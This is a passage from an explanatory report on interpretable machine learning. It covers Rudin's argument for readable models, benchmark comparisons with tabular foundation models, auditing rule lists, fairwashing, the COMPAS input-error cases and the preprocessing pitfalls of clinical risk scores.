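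Doctors may also be tempted to use the score for predictions it was not built to make. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (2026) examined whether the score could identify critically ill patients who would not wake properly after sedation or would die in hospital. The study used existing records from several centres, and it cautions that such measures still need careful validation as predictors of recovery.

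## What short readable models offer as baselines

A rule list or risk score can be worth building even if another model makes the predictions. It gives developers a level of accuracy that an opaque model has to beat, and it lets other people look for mistakes in the rules and in the data behind them.

### Rudin's case for readable models

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying additive models and more complex ones, and measuring how much accuracy each step adds. If the gain is negligible, the simpler model is preferable because it is easier to understand.

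In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the stronger claim that, for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, developers should build models people can read instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. The claim became widely known through a 2019 journal version of the paper. She gives four reasons for it.

Rudin argues that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones. She limits this claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of prior offences, and makes an exception for images, speech and some language tasks. Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved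 the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were sparse.

Her second reason is that explanations can misdescribe the model. An explanation here is a simpler model that approximates the opaque one. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%. Even an explanation that usually agrees with the model may rely on different variables. Suppose an opaque model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A rule based on race might reproduce many of its predictions, although the model never uses race.

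Explanations may also leave out too much. A heat map can show which part of an X-ray a neural network relies on, but not how the network uses that part. Finally, an opaque prediction is hard to combine with facts the model lacks. According to Rudin, the COMPAS score for reoffending ignores how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to allow for that separately. A judge who can't see the model's inputs may not know to do so.

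The last three reasons show that an explained opaque model is a poor substitute for a readable one. The argument still depends heavily on the first reason, because the other three don't establish that the readable model is accurate enough. Rudin wrote that she had not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needed a completely opaque model.

Rudin also acknowledges two obstacles to readable models. Companies can charge for predictions from a secret model, but nobody would pay for each use of a three-rule list. Readable models can also take more computing time and more expert knowledge to build. She accepts that opaque models are useful benchmarks too, because they show how accurate a readable model should be.

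### Grote's reservations about medicine

Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) defends readable models in medicine, but only under certain conditions. Grote distinguishes a strong approach, which uses simple models such as regressions and decision trees, from a moderate one, which builds readable parts into a neural network. He doubts that the strong approach is feasible for many clinical tasks. The studies in which machine learning matched medical experts at diagnosis from images all used deep neural networks, and Grote thinks a regression or a tree is unlikely to replace them. A rule list can use a condition such as "irregular shape", but a person or a program must first find that shape in the image.

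For the moderate approach, Grote discusses a neural network that Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, built in 2021 to judge whether breast lesions are cancerous. It compares parts of a mammogram with typical examples, which it learned with the help of radiologists' markings. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote points out that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have performed, so nobody knows how much the readable parts reduced accuracy.

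Grote also stresses that Rudin's claim about accuracy is empirical, and that a new kind of model could refute it. People would then have to choose between a model that performs extremely well under some conditions but can fail badly, and one whose behaviour they understand and can expect to be stable. He prefers the second for medicine, and cites an eye-disease model that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

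Some philosophers, such as London, would instead judge medical models as doctors judge drugs, by testing them in randomized trials even if nobody fully understands how they work. Grote agrees that trials matter, but he argues that a model's results transfer less reliably than a drug's, even between hospitals in the same city. Readable models have this problem too. The EuroSCORE formula was public, but it came to overestimate deaths as surgery improved. Grote says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well on new patients.

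### How large the accuracy gap is

Since Rudin wrote, developers have introduced tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables so that they need little or no further training to make predictions from a new one. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared them with older methods on 94 biomedical data sets, ranging from health records to gene activity. The table shows six of the 21 models in the main comparison. CatBoost is a boosted-tree method, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each built to reduce the errors of the earlier ones.

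| Model | Type | Average rank out of 21 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | foundation model | 8.0 | 0.836 |
| TabDPT | foundation model | 8.4 | 0.865 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 9.1 | 0.823 |
| Lasso | linear model | 11.4 | 0.758 |
| Random forest | many trees | 11.6 | 0.778 |
| Decision tree | single tree | 18.8 | 0.279 |

The score is 1 for the best model on each data set and 0 for the worst, so it doesn't show how far apart their AUCs are. If the AUCs on a data set ran from 0.70 to 0.80, scores of 0.836 and 0.758 would correspond to AUCs of 0.784 and 0.776, and few hospitals would care about the difference. If they ran from 0.55 to 0.95, the same scores would correspond to an AUC difference of about 0.03.

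No model was best on every data set. Foundation models were among the top five on 88 data sets, and the group of simpler methods that includes the lasso was among them on 41. This group did relatively better when there were many features for each patient, as in small studies that measure thousands of genes. Some of its successes may not come from readable models, since the group includes support vector machines, and a lasso with thousands of inputs may keep too many for anyone to read. The lasso was much faster than TabICLv2, typically making 1,000 predictions in 0.005 seconds rather than 24.

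Evidence from other fields also favours foundation models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 loan-default data sets. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites the broad TabArena benchmark, in which TabPFN-2.5 substantially outperformed tuned tree-based models. It also cites a test in which an earlier version, TabPFN v2, performed poorly when the available features changed.

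A model that ranks patients well by risk may still estimate their risks poorly. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) compared three foundation models with logistic regression on simulated patients, because their true risks are known. It notes that early clinical studies found TabPFN at least as good as logistic regression at ranking patients, but less well calibrated for rare outcomes. It also cites a systematic review that found no benefit over logistic regression in clinical prediction from the machine-learning methods that preceded foundation models.

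Together, these results weaken Rudin's claim as a general rule about structured data. The gap is often small for clinical records with well-chosen features and for data sets with few patients and many features. It tends to be larger when there are many cases to learn from, and largest for images and sound, which Rudin had already excluded from the claim.

The choice of readable model also affects the gap. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 methods on 216 data sets but did not include boosted trees or foundation models. For yes-or-no outcomes, Explainable Boosting Machines had a slight lead, and most of the others, including optimal trees and logistic regression, performed about equally well. For numeric outcomes, Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were clearly ahead of linear models. A developer who has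 tried only a linear model may therefore blame readability for errors that a readable model able to fit curves would fix.

A weak baseline makes an opaque model look better than it is. In the stroke experiment, the random forest's AUC was 0.070 higher than that of the greedy CART tree, but only 0.018 higher than that of the single Bayesian rule list. For this reason, Rudin objects to comparing modern neural networks with CART, which dates from 1984. *TabBioMed* is a limited test of her claim for a similar reason. A single decision tree came last, but the benchmark included no rule lists, whole-number scores or additive models.

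Ferry and colleagues suggest measuring the trade-off between transparency and accuracy separately for each problem. For their hybrid models, they define transparency as the share of cases that the rule list handles instead of the opaque model, and plot accuracy against it. The plot shows how many people could receive a traceable prediction before accuracy starts to fall. Their theory also suggests that a hybrid with an intermediate share can be more accurate than the opaque model alone, because using simple rules for the easy cases reduces overfitting.

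### Auditing a rule list

An auditor can start by counting the people each line captures. Wang and Rudin's *Falling Rule Lists* gives these counts for its hospital readmission list. Line 2, for patients with a poor prognosis who need maximum care, has a risk of 28.4% and captures 278 people, about 79 of whom were readmitted. Line 3 has a risk of 24.6% and captures 337 people, about 83 of whom were readmitted. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 23–34% and 20–29%, so the data don't establish which group is at higher risk. A hospital with room for only one of these groups in a support programme should not rely on the order of the lines to choose between them.

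It also helps to count everyone who meets a condition, including those whom earlier lines captured. Line 4 covers 308 patients with bed sores, but line 1 had already captured 770 others who had bed sores and missed appointments. At least 1,078 patients therefore had bed sores, and the 19.8% risk on line 4 applies to fewer than a third of them. Quoting it as the risk for all patients with bed sores would understate the risk.

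The next step is to check errors by subgroup, which requires the original records or new ones. Suppose a line gives a risk of 20% and applies to 300 patients, 60 of whom return. If 24 of the 200 younger patients return and 36 of the 100 older ones do, the actual rates are 12% and 36%. The printed risk is correct for the line as a whole, but too high for the younger patients and too low for the older ones. Auditors can run the same check on an opaque model if they have its predictions. With a rule list, they can also see which line causes the problem and try splitting it.

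Cut-offs treat very similar people differently. Under the recidivism list from CORELS, the prediction for a man with no prior offences changes from "new charge" to "no new charge" on his 21st birthday, and the same change happens at 23 for a person with two prior offences. The auditor can compare the actual rates for people just below and just above each cut-off. If the rates hardly differ, the cut-off reflects chance or the bands someone chose more than a real change in behaviour. There was already reason to doubt the cut-off at 23, because three of the ten training sets produced a list that extended the rule to age 25.

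The auditor should also look for proxies, which are conditions that partly stand in for something the list doesn't mention. They can matter even when developers have left out a sensitive attribute, as the racial differences in the recidivism list's errors showed. Missed appointments, which appear in four lines of the readmission list, may mean that a patient is too ill to travel, has no car or can't take time off work. The auditor can check for proxies by comparing how often people in different groups meet a condition. Whether a proxy is acceptable depends on the decision. A hospital might reasonably use missed appointments to offer free transport, but not to refuse a patient treatment.

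### Many lists fit almost equally well

An audit of one list can give the impression that its rules are the reasons for the outcome. Often another list with different rules would have done nearly as well. The Rashomon set makes this idea precise. For a reference model h₀, usually the best one found, and a tolerance ε, it contains every model h of the chosen kind for which

error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε

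If the best list is wrong about 35% of people and ε is 1 percentage point, the set contains every list that is wrong about at most 36%.

*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) adapts CORELS to find every rule list whose error is within a set limit, instead of only the best list. Its program, CorelsEnum, extends prefixes as CORELS does, but discards a prefix only if its lower bound on error exceeds that limit. On the Broward County data, with 6,489 people, 64 possible conditions and at most two rules before the default, CorelsEnum found 23,354 lists in about 18 minutes. An earlier method found 40 before it reached a limit of 100 minutes.

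The count of 23,354 includes every list within 15 percentage points of the best, so it is less impressive than it looks. About half of those lists did worse than predicting "no" for everyone, which was 10 points worse than the best list. Only 5,679 were within 9 points of the best.

With a tolerance of 1 point, at least one list in the set contradicted the best list's prediction for 29% of people, a share Mata and colleagues call the ambiguity. Switching to the single list that disagreed most would have changed the prediction for 11%, or about 700 people. They call this share the discrepancy. Someone denied bail because of the best list could fairly ask why the court had not used another one.

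Mata and colleagues also print two lists that are somewhat further from the optimum. The best list was right about 65.2% of people.

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | if any juvenile felony and current charge is a felony: yes | if male and any juvenile crime: yes |
| Line 2 | else if no juvenile misdemeanour and more than 3 prior offences: yes | else if aged 18–20 and no prior offences: yes |
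| Line 3 | else: no | else: no |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Racial difference in share predicted to reoffend | 8.3 points | 5.2 points |

The two lists give different predictions for 32.5% of people. The first list predicts that a woman of 40 with five prior offences and no juvenile record will reoffend, while the second predicts that she will not. The predictions are reversed for a man of 19 with no record of any kind. The rule behind each prediction is clear, but it does not explain why the person would or would not reoffend.

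The first list also contains a rule that an auditor should question. Someone with ten prior offences and no juvenile record gets "yes", but adding a juvenile misdemeanour changes the answer to "no". It is hard to see why an extra offence should count in someone's favour.

A large Rashomon set can also be useful because it lets people choose a model for reasons besides accuracy. The smallest racial difference in the share of people predicted to reoffend was about 10 points among lists within 1 point of the best accuracy, and about 2 points among lists within 7 points. The enumeration shows how much accuracy a court would have to give up for a smaller difference, but not whether the exchange is worthwhile.

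### Rule lists that disguise an unfair model

The same freedom of choice allows a company to mislead people. Suppose its opaque model disadvantages women, and a court or regulator asks it to explain its decisions. The company could search for a rule list that reproduces most of the decisions but looks fairer, and present that list as the explanation. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses its title as the name for this practice and presents a program, LaundryML, built to show that it works.

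LaundryML changes the objective of CORELS to

(1 − β) × disagreement with the opaque model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups in the share who receive a given prediction, such as having a high income. The setting β determines how strongly the program favours lists that look fair. The program produces many lists, and a dishonest company could pick the one that suits it best.

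Aïvodji and colleagues trained a random forest on each of two data sets to act as the opaque model. One forest predicted whether Americans earned over $50,000 a year, and the other predicted reoffending in Broward County. They imagined that a separate group of people had sued over the forest's predictions, and looked for a single rule list that would explain the decisions for the whole group. They kept only lists with at most half the forest's unfairness, and chose the one that agreed with the forest most often.

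| Data | Forest's unfairness | List's unfairness | Agreement with the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (women and men) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An automated auditing tool, FairML, ranked sex as the second most important input to the income forest. For the list, it ranked sex last.

Explaining one decision at a time was even easier. For each of 2,634 women to whom the forest had given the unfavourable prediction, LaundryML with β at 0.9 found a list that reached the same decision and had an unfairness of zero among similar people. For each of 285 black defendants, it found a list with at most half the forest's unfairness. A person who receives only an explanation of their own case would find the deception very hard to detect.

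The explanation for a whole group is easier to challenge. The reoffending list's predictions differed from the forest's for a quarter of the people, so anyone with access to the forest's decisions could show that the list was not the real procedure. Aïvodji and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be slightly lower for people outside the group that had sued, so an auditor can test the list on cases the company did not choose.

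These experiments support Rudin's warning about explanations, but they are not evidence against rule lists that are used to make decisions. Choosing the fairest of several accurate lists is reasonable if the organisation then uses that list, because the lower unfairness applies to its actual decisions. The auditor's first task is to check whether the printed rules are the ones in use.

### What people do with a readable model

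People who rely on a model at work may not study it as carefully as an auditor does. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether seeing inside a model helps its users. The 3,800 participants, American laypeople recruited online, estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

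In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw either no model or one of four versions of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights and prediction or only its prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions, with one exception near the end, so differences in behaviour came mainly from the presentation. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

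People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, while those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Transparency therefore helped people simulate the model only when it was short, which agrees with Lipton's view that a linear model isn't automatically simulatable.

Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants with any version of the model made better estimates than those without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. People who saw the short, transparent version followed it no more closely than those who saw the opaque one with eight features. They said they were slightly more confident in it, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

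The last two apartments were meant to test whether people could catch a mistake. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who could not. They also estimated the actual price of the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, less accurately. People without any model did best on that apartment. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, produced much the same results.

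The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw a model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who received no warning, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less. The warning largely removed this difference and helped people correct the model whether or not they saw the weights.

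Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that software should flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, and perhaps hide the model's details until users request them. These ideas would be easy to try in a clinic, but the experiments don't show that they would work there. The participants were not experts, the stakes were low and the model was linear. A doctor using a rule list has fewer numbers to look at and may know better which patients are unusual.

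The experiments also illustrate the difference between using a model and auditing it. The researchers read the model's weights, noticed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed their unusual apartments accordingly. They found the flaw because they had time and a reason to look for it. Participants who saw the same weights while estimating one price after another mostly missed it.

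## Getting the inputs: feature sets and preprocessing

Before a doctor can apply the first rule of a stroke model, somebody usually has to find the inputs in the patient's record, decide what counts as a yes and handle missing values. Participants in the apartment experiments didn't have to do this work, because they received the number of bathrooms and the floor area with each apartment.

### Counting the inputs

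The number of inputs developers consider is a poor guide to how hard a model is to use. Letham and colleagues ran Bayesian Rule Lists on 4,146 drugs and conditions, plus age and sex, but the resulting seven-line stroke list uses only five conditions and age. The other inputs added computing time during training, but doctors using the list don't have to look them up.

Some patients need even fewer facts. Lines 1 and 5 of the stroke list apply only to people over 60, so for a 58-year-old, a doctor can ignore hemiplegia and altered consciousness and needs only the age and three conditions. A 78-year-old who reaches the default rule needs all six facts. The hospital readmission list mentions seven facts, but a patient with no bed sores, no missed appointments and no need for maximum care matches none of the first seven lines. Whether the patient has mood problems then determines the prediction.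 Such patients make up 4,356 of the 7,944, or 55%.

A weighted sum has no such shortcut, because every input with a nonzero weight can change the total. In the comparisons described earlier, the lasso kept 17 variables in the model of deaths in intensive care and 21 in the mushroom model, and with thousands of candidates it may keep dozens. The user has to find the value of every variable kept, even those with tiny weights, for each new case.

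### How entry errors add up

If each input has a probability p of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one of n inputs is wrong is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows the result when p is 1%.

| Inputs | Example | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | CHADS2 | 4.9% |
| 17 | the lasso for intensive care | 15.7% |
| 26 | answers behind the COMPAS score for violence | 23.0% |
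| 137 | the full COMPAS questionnaire | 74.8% |

The last figure comes from Rudin's slides *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, which use it to argue against complicated models. The figure develops a warning in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) that a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every questionnaire. That warning is exaggerated, because at 1% the average questionnaire would contain 1.4 errors, about 40% would contain two or more, and a quarter would contain none. The 1% rate is also assumed, not measured.

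The violence score needs far fewer answers than the whole questionnaire, and equivant counts only six inputs. Equivant probably counts each subscale as one input, since the published equation for the violence score contains two ages and three subscales. But each subscale combines several answers, and the risk of entry errors depends on how many answers someone has to fill in.

A shorter model has fewer inputs to get wrong, but each error can change the result more. If someone wrongly records a mini-stroke for the 78-year-old woman with hypertension and diabetes, her risk on the stroke list rises from 8.7% to 23.8%. In a sum of 30 small weights, most single errors would change the result much less. Some errors don't affect a list's result at all, such as a wrong entry for altered consciousness when the patient has already stopped at line 2.

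### A wrong parole score and a wrong bail score

The best-documented COMPAS error concerns Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes how a parole board turned him down in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction, but the official who filled in his form had answered yes to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?"

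Rodríguez could see the answers on his form but not the formula, so he compared results with other prisoners. One man's form matched his except for question 19. Another prisoner was then reassessed with only that answer changed, from yes to no, and that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. A prison official agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody issued a new score, and he faced the board again in January 2017 with the old score. He won parole anyway and left prison that May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

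Rudin and colleagues conclude that people need to see both a score's inputs and how the score uses them. The case is a better argument for open models than for short ones. Question 19 calls for an opinion, and Washington Monthly reports that some prisoners with recent violence on their records had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked no. A five-item checklist with the same question would have the same weakness.

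A short, open score can still go wrong if its inputs are wrong, as appears to have happened in San Francisco in 2017. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors, including age and criminal history, to help judges decide whom to release before trial. If each factor had a 1% error rate, the score would contain at least one error for 8.6% of people. A judge followed its recommendation and released a 19-year-old man who, within a week, was accused of taking part in a murder. In KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017), the head of the organisation that ran the tool for the sheriff's office said that her staff appeared to have miscalculated the days he had previously spent in jail. According to TRAILS's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*, the district attorney's office said that staff had failed to enter an earlier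 jail term, and that the tool would otherwise have recommended keeping him in custody.

With an open formula, anyone who finds such a mistake can calculate the correct score, which Rodríguez could not do. Rudin and colleagues describe the San Francisco mistake as a typing error. However, the organisation promised to retrain its staff in interpreting the different ways jail sentences appear on criminal records, which suggests that staff misread the record rather than mistyped it.

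Wrong inputs may also explain some strange scores in Broward County. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, the published version of the 2018 study, lists a person with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible COMPAS score for violence. The researchers argue that this should be impossible unless someone entered the person's history incorrectly or left it out. They can't confirm this error because the COMPAS formula is secret.

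Rudin and colleagues had a similar problem with their own data, because they had counted charges, whereas the company said that COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated part of the analysis with arrests, the link between criminal history and the COMPAS score became somewhat clearer. The same ambiguity affects readable models. Suppose a 30-year-old has two earlier arrests that led to four charges. The CORELS list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences, so it predicts one for this person if the court counts charges, but not if the court counts arrests.

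### Diagnosis codes as inputs

Medical conditions are at least as hard to determine as prior offences. Letham and colleagues took the conditions in the stroke list from codes in Medicaid claims, and counted a condition as absent if its code was missing.

Line 5, "altered state of consciousness and age over 60", refers to a code in the patient's past record, but a doctor at the bedside would naturally apply it to a patient who is drowsy, confused or unconscious now. An alert woman of 72 meets the condition if a hospital recorded that code four years ago, while a man of 72 who arrives confused today, with no such code, does not. The printed list omits which diagnoses the code covers, what caused the altered state and how long it lasted. A doctor would need the code's definition and the patient's claims history to apply the rule as the researchers did.

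The absence of a code is weak evidence that a patient doesn't have the disease. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (2026) reviewed about 280 studies that checked diagnosis codes against another source. Codes had moderate to high accuracy in identifying people with a condition and high to very high accuracy in identifying people without it. The share of true cases the codes picked up varied substantially. These results are uncertain because 45% of the studies had a high risk of bias in the source they used for the true diagnosis.

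Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people have diabetes and that a moderately accurate code identifies 210 of them, with no false alarms. Of the 790 people without the code, 90 (11%) have diabetes. A program that treats a missing code as "no diabetes" would give each of those 90 people one CHADS2 point too few.

Patients whose condition is not coded also differ from those whose condition is. *Validity and Predictors of Medical Claims Coding for the Identification of Patients* (2026) examined almost a million patients with a recorded body mass index of 30 or more. Those with an obesity code had more other illnesses, used more medication and had more contact with the health system than those without one. The study suggests that some practices may code more conscientiously, which would make their patients look sicker. A code may therefore partly reflect how much care a patient receives and who recorded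 it.

None of this makes the stroke list wrong for insurance records, because the 23.8% on line 3 describes people with a code for a mini-stroke, however many cases the codes miss. Software that reads the same kind of claims could apply the rule consistently. But the list's risk estimates may be too high when a doctor answers from a conversation with the patient instead. If uncoded mini-strokes tend to be milder, the doctor's "yes" will include people at lower risk than the coded group, and 23.8% will be too high for them. The default rule's 8.7% may also be too high for the patients who still fall under it, because in the training data that group included people with uncoded mini-strokes.

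Codes also contain little information about how ill someone is. *(Alzheimer's) dementia in adults with Down syndrome in Germany* (2026), which used German insurance claims, notes that claims lack details of severity, that doctors may enter a general diagnosis instead of a specific one, and that financial incentives can lead to miscoding. In the stroke list, the separate code for hemiplegia provides some information about severity. If a hospital records only a cerebrovascular disorder for a 75-year-old with hemiplegia, the patient matches line 2 instead of line 1, and the predicted risk falls from 58.9% to 47.8%.

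### Turning a record into inputs

Preprocessing turns the raw record into the yes-or-no conditions or numbers that a model uses. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues say that readable models may still be unsuitable for the bedside, partly because of preprocessing and inputs that are not always available. The table separates the decisions developers can make in advance from the work required for each patient.

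| Step | Decided in advance | Work for each patient | Can a person do it by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping codes | which codes count as each condition | search the record for them | only if the record is short |
| Choosing a time window | how far back to look | ignore entries outside the window | yes, if the entries have dates |
| Filling a gap with the last value | how old the value may be | look it up | yes, with access to the chart |
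| Filling a gap with the median | the median in the training data | use that number | yes, if the model's instructions include it |
| Filling a gap with a later value | the choice of this method | wait for the value | no, and software can do it only with past records |
| Binarisation | the cut-offs | compare the value with them | yes |

The printed rules show the cut-offs but few of the other preprocessing decisions, so a mistake in one of them can change a patient's prediction without changing the printed rules.

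#### Mapping codes

The stroke data came from several American states, and a research programme had already mapped them to a common data model. A hospital using the list would have to map its own codes to the same conditions. American diagnosis codes also changed from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in 2015, the year the stroke list appeared, so today's records need a further translation between the two systems. If whoever builds the map misses a code, every patient with that code gets a "no" for that condition, without any warning.

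Even a familiar score can be defined differently in different databases. *Young Male Patients with Atrial Fibrillation and CHA2DS2-VASc Score of 1*, a nationwide study in Taiwan, counted hypertension and diabetes only if their codes appeared more than twice in outpatient visits, and heart failure only if it was a hospital discharge diagnosis. The *AF-React study* calculated the same score from primary-care codes in northern Portugal and lists no such requirements. If a 60-year-old man's doctor has recorded diabetes once and treats his heart failure entirely outside hospital, and he has no other risk factors, he would have 2 points under the Portuguese definitions and 0 under the Taiwanese ones.

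Stricter definitions reduce false positives but miss more patients, and a hospital can measure both effects by reading charts. *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* (2026) measured them for 23 chronic conditions at UCLA Health, a hospital system in Los Angeles. For each condition, reviewers read 20 charts of patients with at least one code and 20 of patients with at least two. They also searched 50 charts for conditions that had no code. Samples this small give only rough estimates. For example, if a review confirmed the disease in 18 of 20 charts, the true share could be from about 70% to 97%.

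A hospital can also compare the software's answers with those of doctors. For *Quality Improvement in the Preoperative Evaluation* (2022), three physicians calculated CHA2DS2-VASc scores by hand from patients' records for comparison with automatic scores. They reported each item as well as the total, which matters because a missed case of diabetes and a false case of hypertension would leave the total unchanged.

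#### Choosing a time window

The stroke list uses each patient's entire earlier record, and a longer record gives a code more chances to appear. Suppose a woman of 78 had a mini-stroke eight years ago and has none of the list's other diagnoses. At a hospital with ten years of records, she would match line 3, "transient ischaemic attack", and get a risk of 23.8%. At a hospital that changed its computer system five years ago and didn't transfer the old entries, the same list would give her 8.7%.

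A person can apply a time window by hand if the record has dates. This is harder when relying on patients' memory, since they may not know whether an illness occurred four or six years ago.

The outcome also needs a time window, and a mistake in that window can go unnoticed for a long time. A faulty cut-off let 998 extra reoffenders into the ProPublica data, and the error became obvious only when Barenstein plotted reoffenders and other people separately by the date of their COMPAS assessment.

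The error hardly changed COMPAS's overall accuracy, which helps explain why other researchers missed it for three years. It affects predicted risks more. If the extra reoffenders were spread evenly, a group with a true reoffending rate of 20% would appear to have one of about 26%. A rule list learned from these data could have the wrong risk on every line, and nobody could tell by reading it.

#### Filling gaps

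The stroke list counts a missing code as a "no", so gaps in a patient's record aren't obvious. This is convenient for software but risky for patients with short records. Someone who joined Medicaid last month may have had several strokes and still have no codes. The list would place this patient on one of its last two lines, which give a stroke risk of 4.6% or 8.7%. Letham and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring a year of earlier records, but a clinic can't turn away patients who lack them.

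A missing measurement, such as weight or blood glucose, can't be filled in as "no", so developers have to fill the gap another way. Using the last recorded value works well for things that change slowly. The Portuguese primary-care software described in *AF-React study* estimates kidney function whenever a new creatinine result arrives, using that result and the patient's last recorded weight. The estimate comes from the Cockcroft-Gault formula and is proportional to weight, so if a patient weighed 80 kg at the last weighing and now weighs 64 kg, it will be 25% too high. The screen may show the estimate with today's date even though the weight is years old.

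Another common choice is to replace missing values with the median of the training data. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that anyone can read: if blood glucose is above 127.5 mg/dL and body mass index is above 29.8, predict diabetes. The program that learned this rule had first filled in missing measurements with the training median and rescaled every value. This puts every patient with a missing glucose value on the same side of the cut-off. If the median were 117, for instance, the rule would never predict diabetes for these patients, however high their actual glucose.

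Developers who work with old records can also fill a gap with a later value, which makes a model look better than it is. Suppose doctors measure blood lactate only when a patient gets worse. If a developer uses the first later measurement as the admission value, the model's input contains a sign of the deterioration it is supposed to predict. The model's AUC goes up, and "lactate above 4" looks like a sensible rule, but the value does not exist yet at admission. The obesity study accepted codes from up to six months after the body mass measurement, which is reasonable for checking how well doctors code. A prediction model that used the same window for its inputs could not run until six months after the measurement.

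With a short model, a doctor can work out the prediction for each possible answer instead of filling in a missing one. If nobody knows whether the 78-year-old woman with hypertension and diabetes has had a mini-stroke, her risk on the stroke list is either 8.7% or 23.8%, and her CHADS2 score is either 3 or 5. The missing fact matters only if her treatment would differ between the two cases, and then the doctor knows to settle that question first.

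#### Binarisation

Comparing a measurement with a cut-off is easy to do by hand if the cut-off is clear. The stroke list uses "age over 60", while the sleep apnoea score gives points for "age 60 or over", so a patient who is exactly 60 meets only the second condition. The Taiwanese study's description of CHA2DS2-VASc gives one point for ages 65 to 74 and two for "more than 75 years", which literally gives a 75-year-old no points for age. The wording is probably a mistake, since the score itself gives two points from age 75, but a programmer who copied the description could build the error into a calculator.

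Mismatched units cause another kind of error. Many countries measure blood glucose in mmol/L, in which 127.5 mg/dL is about 7.1. A nurse who saw a glucose of 9 would realize that a cut-off of 127.5 must be in other units. If software compared the two numbers without converting them, no patient would ever meet the rule.

Cut-offs may also depend on the population. AutoScore takes its default cut-offs from percentiles of the training data. A hospital that uses the published cut-offs will give each patient the same points as the original hospital would, but if its software recalculates the percentiles from local patients, the same heart rate may earn different points in the two hospitals. According to Rudin and colleagues, COMPAS also uses a local population, converting a raw score to a final score from 1 to 10 by comparison with it, so two people with identical answers can get different scores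 in different places.

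## Doing the calculation: order, arithmetic and software

Once the inputs are right, the user of a rule list has to follow its lines in order but does no arithmetic. A logistic regression requires decimal multiplication and an exponential, though its terms can be worked out in any order.

### A logistic regression by hand

Suppose an invented model predicts the risk of a serious complication after surgery from age in years and creatinine in mg/dL:

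log-odds = −2.1 + 0.41 × (age − 62)/14 + 0.63 × (creatinine − 1.1)/0.6

Developers often rescale inputs before training by subtracting the average in the training data and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. For age, the average here is 62 years and the standard deviation is 14. A patient of 76 with a creatinine of 1.7 is one standard deviation above average on both inputs, so the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are −2.1 + 0.41 + 0.63 = −1.06. The risk is 1/(1 + e^1.06), or about 26%.

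The rescaling looks like extra work for the user, but the developer can do it once for everyone. Dividing 0.41 by 14 gives a weight of 0.0293 per year, dividing 0.63 by 0.6 gives 1.05 per mg/dL, and the averages move into the constant:

log-odds = −5.07 + 0.0293 × age + 1.05 × creatinine

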